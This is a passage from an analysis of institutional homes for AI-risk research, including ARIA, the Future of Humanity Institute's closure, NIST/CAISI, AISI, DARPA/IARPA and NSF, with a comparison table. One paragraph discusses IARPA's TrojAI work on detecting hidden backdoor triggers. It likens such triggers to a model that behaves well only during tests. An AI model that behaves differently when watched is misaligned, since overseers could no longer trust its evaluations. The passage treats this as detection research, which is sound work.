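The British government took almost the opposite approach when it created ARIA, the agency that funds Safeguarded AI. Parliament passed the law creating the agency in 2022, and it opened in 2023 with £800 million for its first few years. ARIA hires programme directors, mostly scientists or engineers, who each design a programme and choose its projects. Ministers set the total budget and can give orders on national security, but they do not approve individual projects. The law allows ARIA to accept a high risk of failure for the chance of a large benefit. It also lets ministers dissolve the agency, but not until ten years after the law passed.

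ARIA is also exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone can ask most British public bodies for documents. The government said that answering requests would burden a very small staff. Critics replied that DARPA, the model for ARIA, manages to answer the requests that the equivalent American law requires it to. The critics' argument seems stronger, because the agency could have asked for more staff, and journalists and rival scientists have few other ways to check how a programme director spends tens of millions of pounds.

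The exemption probably does little against ridicule, since ARIA publishes the aims of its programmes and names the teams it funds. In 2025 it announced about £57 million for research on cooling the climate, including a few small outdoor experiments, and newspapers reported that scientists were going to dim the sun. More than 100,000 people signed a petition to ban geoengineering, and Parliament debated it. ARIA still made the awards. Secrecy did not protect the programme, since its funding was public. It more likely went ahead because no minister had to sign each grant and then defend it.

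Safeguarded AI has the same protection. Its programme director, David Dalrymple, set out to fund work on mathematical guarantees for AI systems when many computer scientists doubted that such guarantees were possible for anything complicated. An ordinary review committee might well have refused to fund it. But this arrangement depends heavily on one person's judgment. Programme directors serve for a few years, and the next one may be interested in something else.

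### The Future of Humanity Institute

A university can close an unusual research group without any politician's involvement, even though it seems to offer shelter from politicians. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and it became one of the first academic centres to study the long-term risks of AI. Private donors provided most of its later funding. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

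The institute's staff wrote in a closing statement that they had faced growing administrative obstacles in the Faculty of Philosophy, where the university had placed them. The faculty stopped them from raising money or hiring in 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The detailed account comes only from the staff, because Oxford said little in public beyond thanking the institute and explaining that the university regularly reviews how it organises research.

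There is no good evidence that ridicule caused the closure. In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for a racist email he had written in the 1990s. The email embarrassed the university, but the hiring freeze had begun more than two years earlier. The institute's staff blamed the closure on a mismatch between their fast-growing, multidisciplinary group and a faculty with slow procedures and other priorities. SETI had a similar weakness because no established discipline fully adopted it.

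Private donors were willing to fund the institute, but a group inside a university cannot spend donations on staff if its faculty forbids it to hire. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which began within the institute, had already left Oxford in 2021 to become independent, and it survived.

### Five hosts for AI risk research

The same five features give a rough comparison of the places where a government could put research on AI risk:

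| Host | Who approves projects | Own budget line | Legal duty | Related mission | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards agency (CAISI at NIST) | Agency managers under the Commerce Secretary | A named ceiling | None yet | Strong for testing | Chooses which evaluations to release |
| Science ministry (AISI) | Officials under a minister | A published budget | None | Strong | Extensive, with security exceptions |
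| Defence or intelligence agency (DARPA, IARPA) | Programme managers and directors | Public at DARPA, secret at IARPA | None for AI risk | Strong if the work has a security use | Selective |
| University programme (NSF grants) | NSF officials after peer review; appointees under the 2025 order | Usually none for a single grant | None | Broad | Public summaries and papers |
| ARIA | Programme directors | One budget for the whole agency | None for AI risk | Strong for speculative work | Voluntary, apart from annual accounts |

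A standards agency is a good place to test existing models. NIST's work is measurement, a word that is hard to ridicule. But the agency has little reason to defend mathematics about machines that do not exist, and legislators can easily find CAISI's funding because its ceiling is listed by name.

The British science ministry has given AISI far more money, and some political protection for as long as ministers like it. Because no law defines AISI's work, ministers can change its direction quickly, as they did when they dropped bias from its remit. This is a normal part of democratic government, and a future minister could drop research on loss of control in the same way.

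Defence and intelligence agencies have funded relevant work without attracting ridicule. In 2019 IARPA started TrojAI, a programme to detect AI models in which someone has hidden a trigger for bad behaviour, and NIST helped to test the methods. This work is relevant to long-term risk because a model that misbehaves only on a secret signal is a simple version of one that behaves well only during tests. But an intelligence agency wants to know whether an enemy has planted such a trigger, and may lose interest if the model developed the behaviour by itself. Researchers may also be unable to publish results that developers elsewhere need.

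University grants spread the risk across many small projects, so ridicule of one study need not endanger the others. They also give critics the most material, because every NSF award has a public, searchable summary. The 2025 order adds a political check at the stage where peer reviewers used to have the most influence.

ARIA looks like the best of these hosts for theoretical research that may take years to prove useful, since it can fund a strange idea without asking a minister or a committee to endorse it. It would be a poor host for the tests governments use to decide whether a model is safe to release. Companies and the public need to be able to challenge the test results, but would have no right to see the documents behind them.
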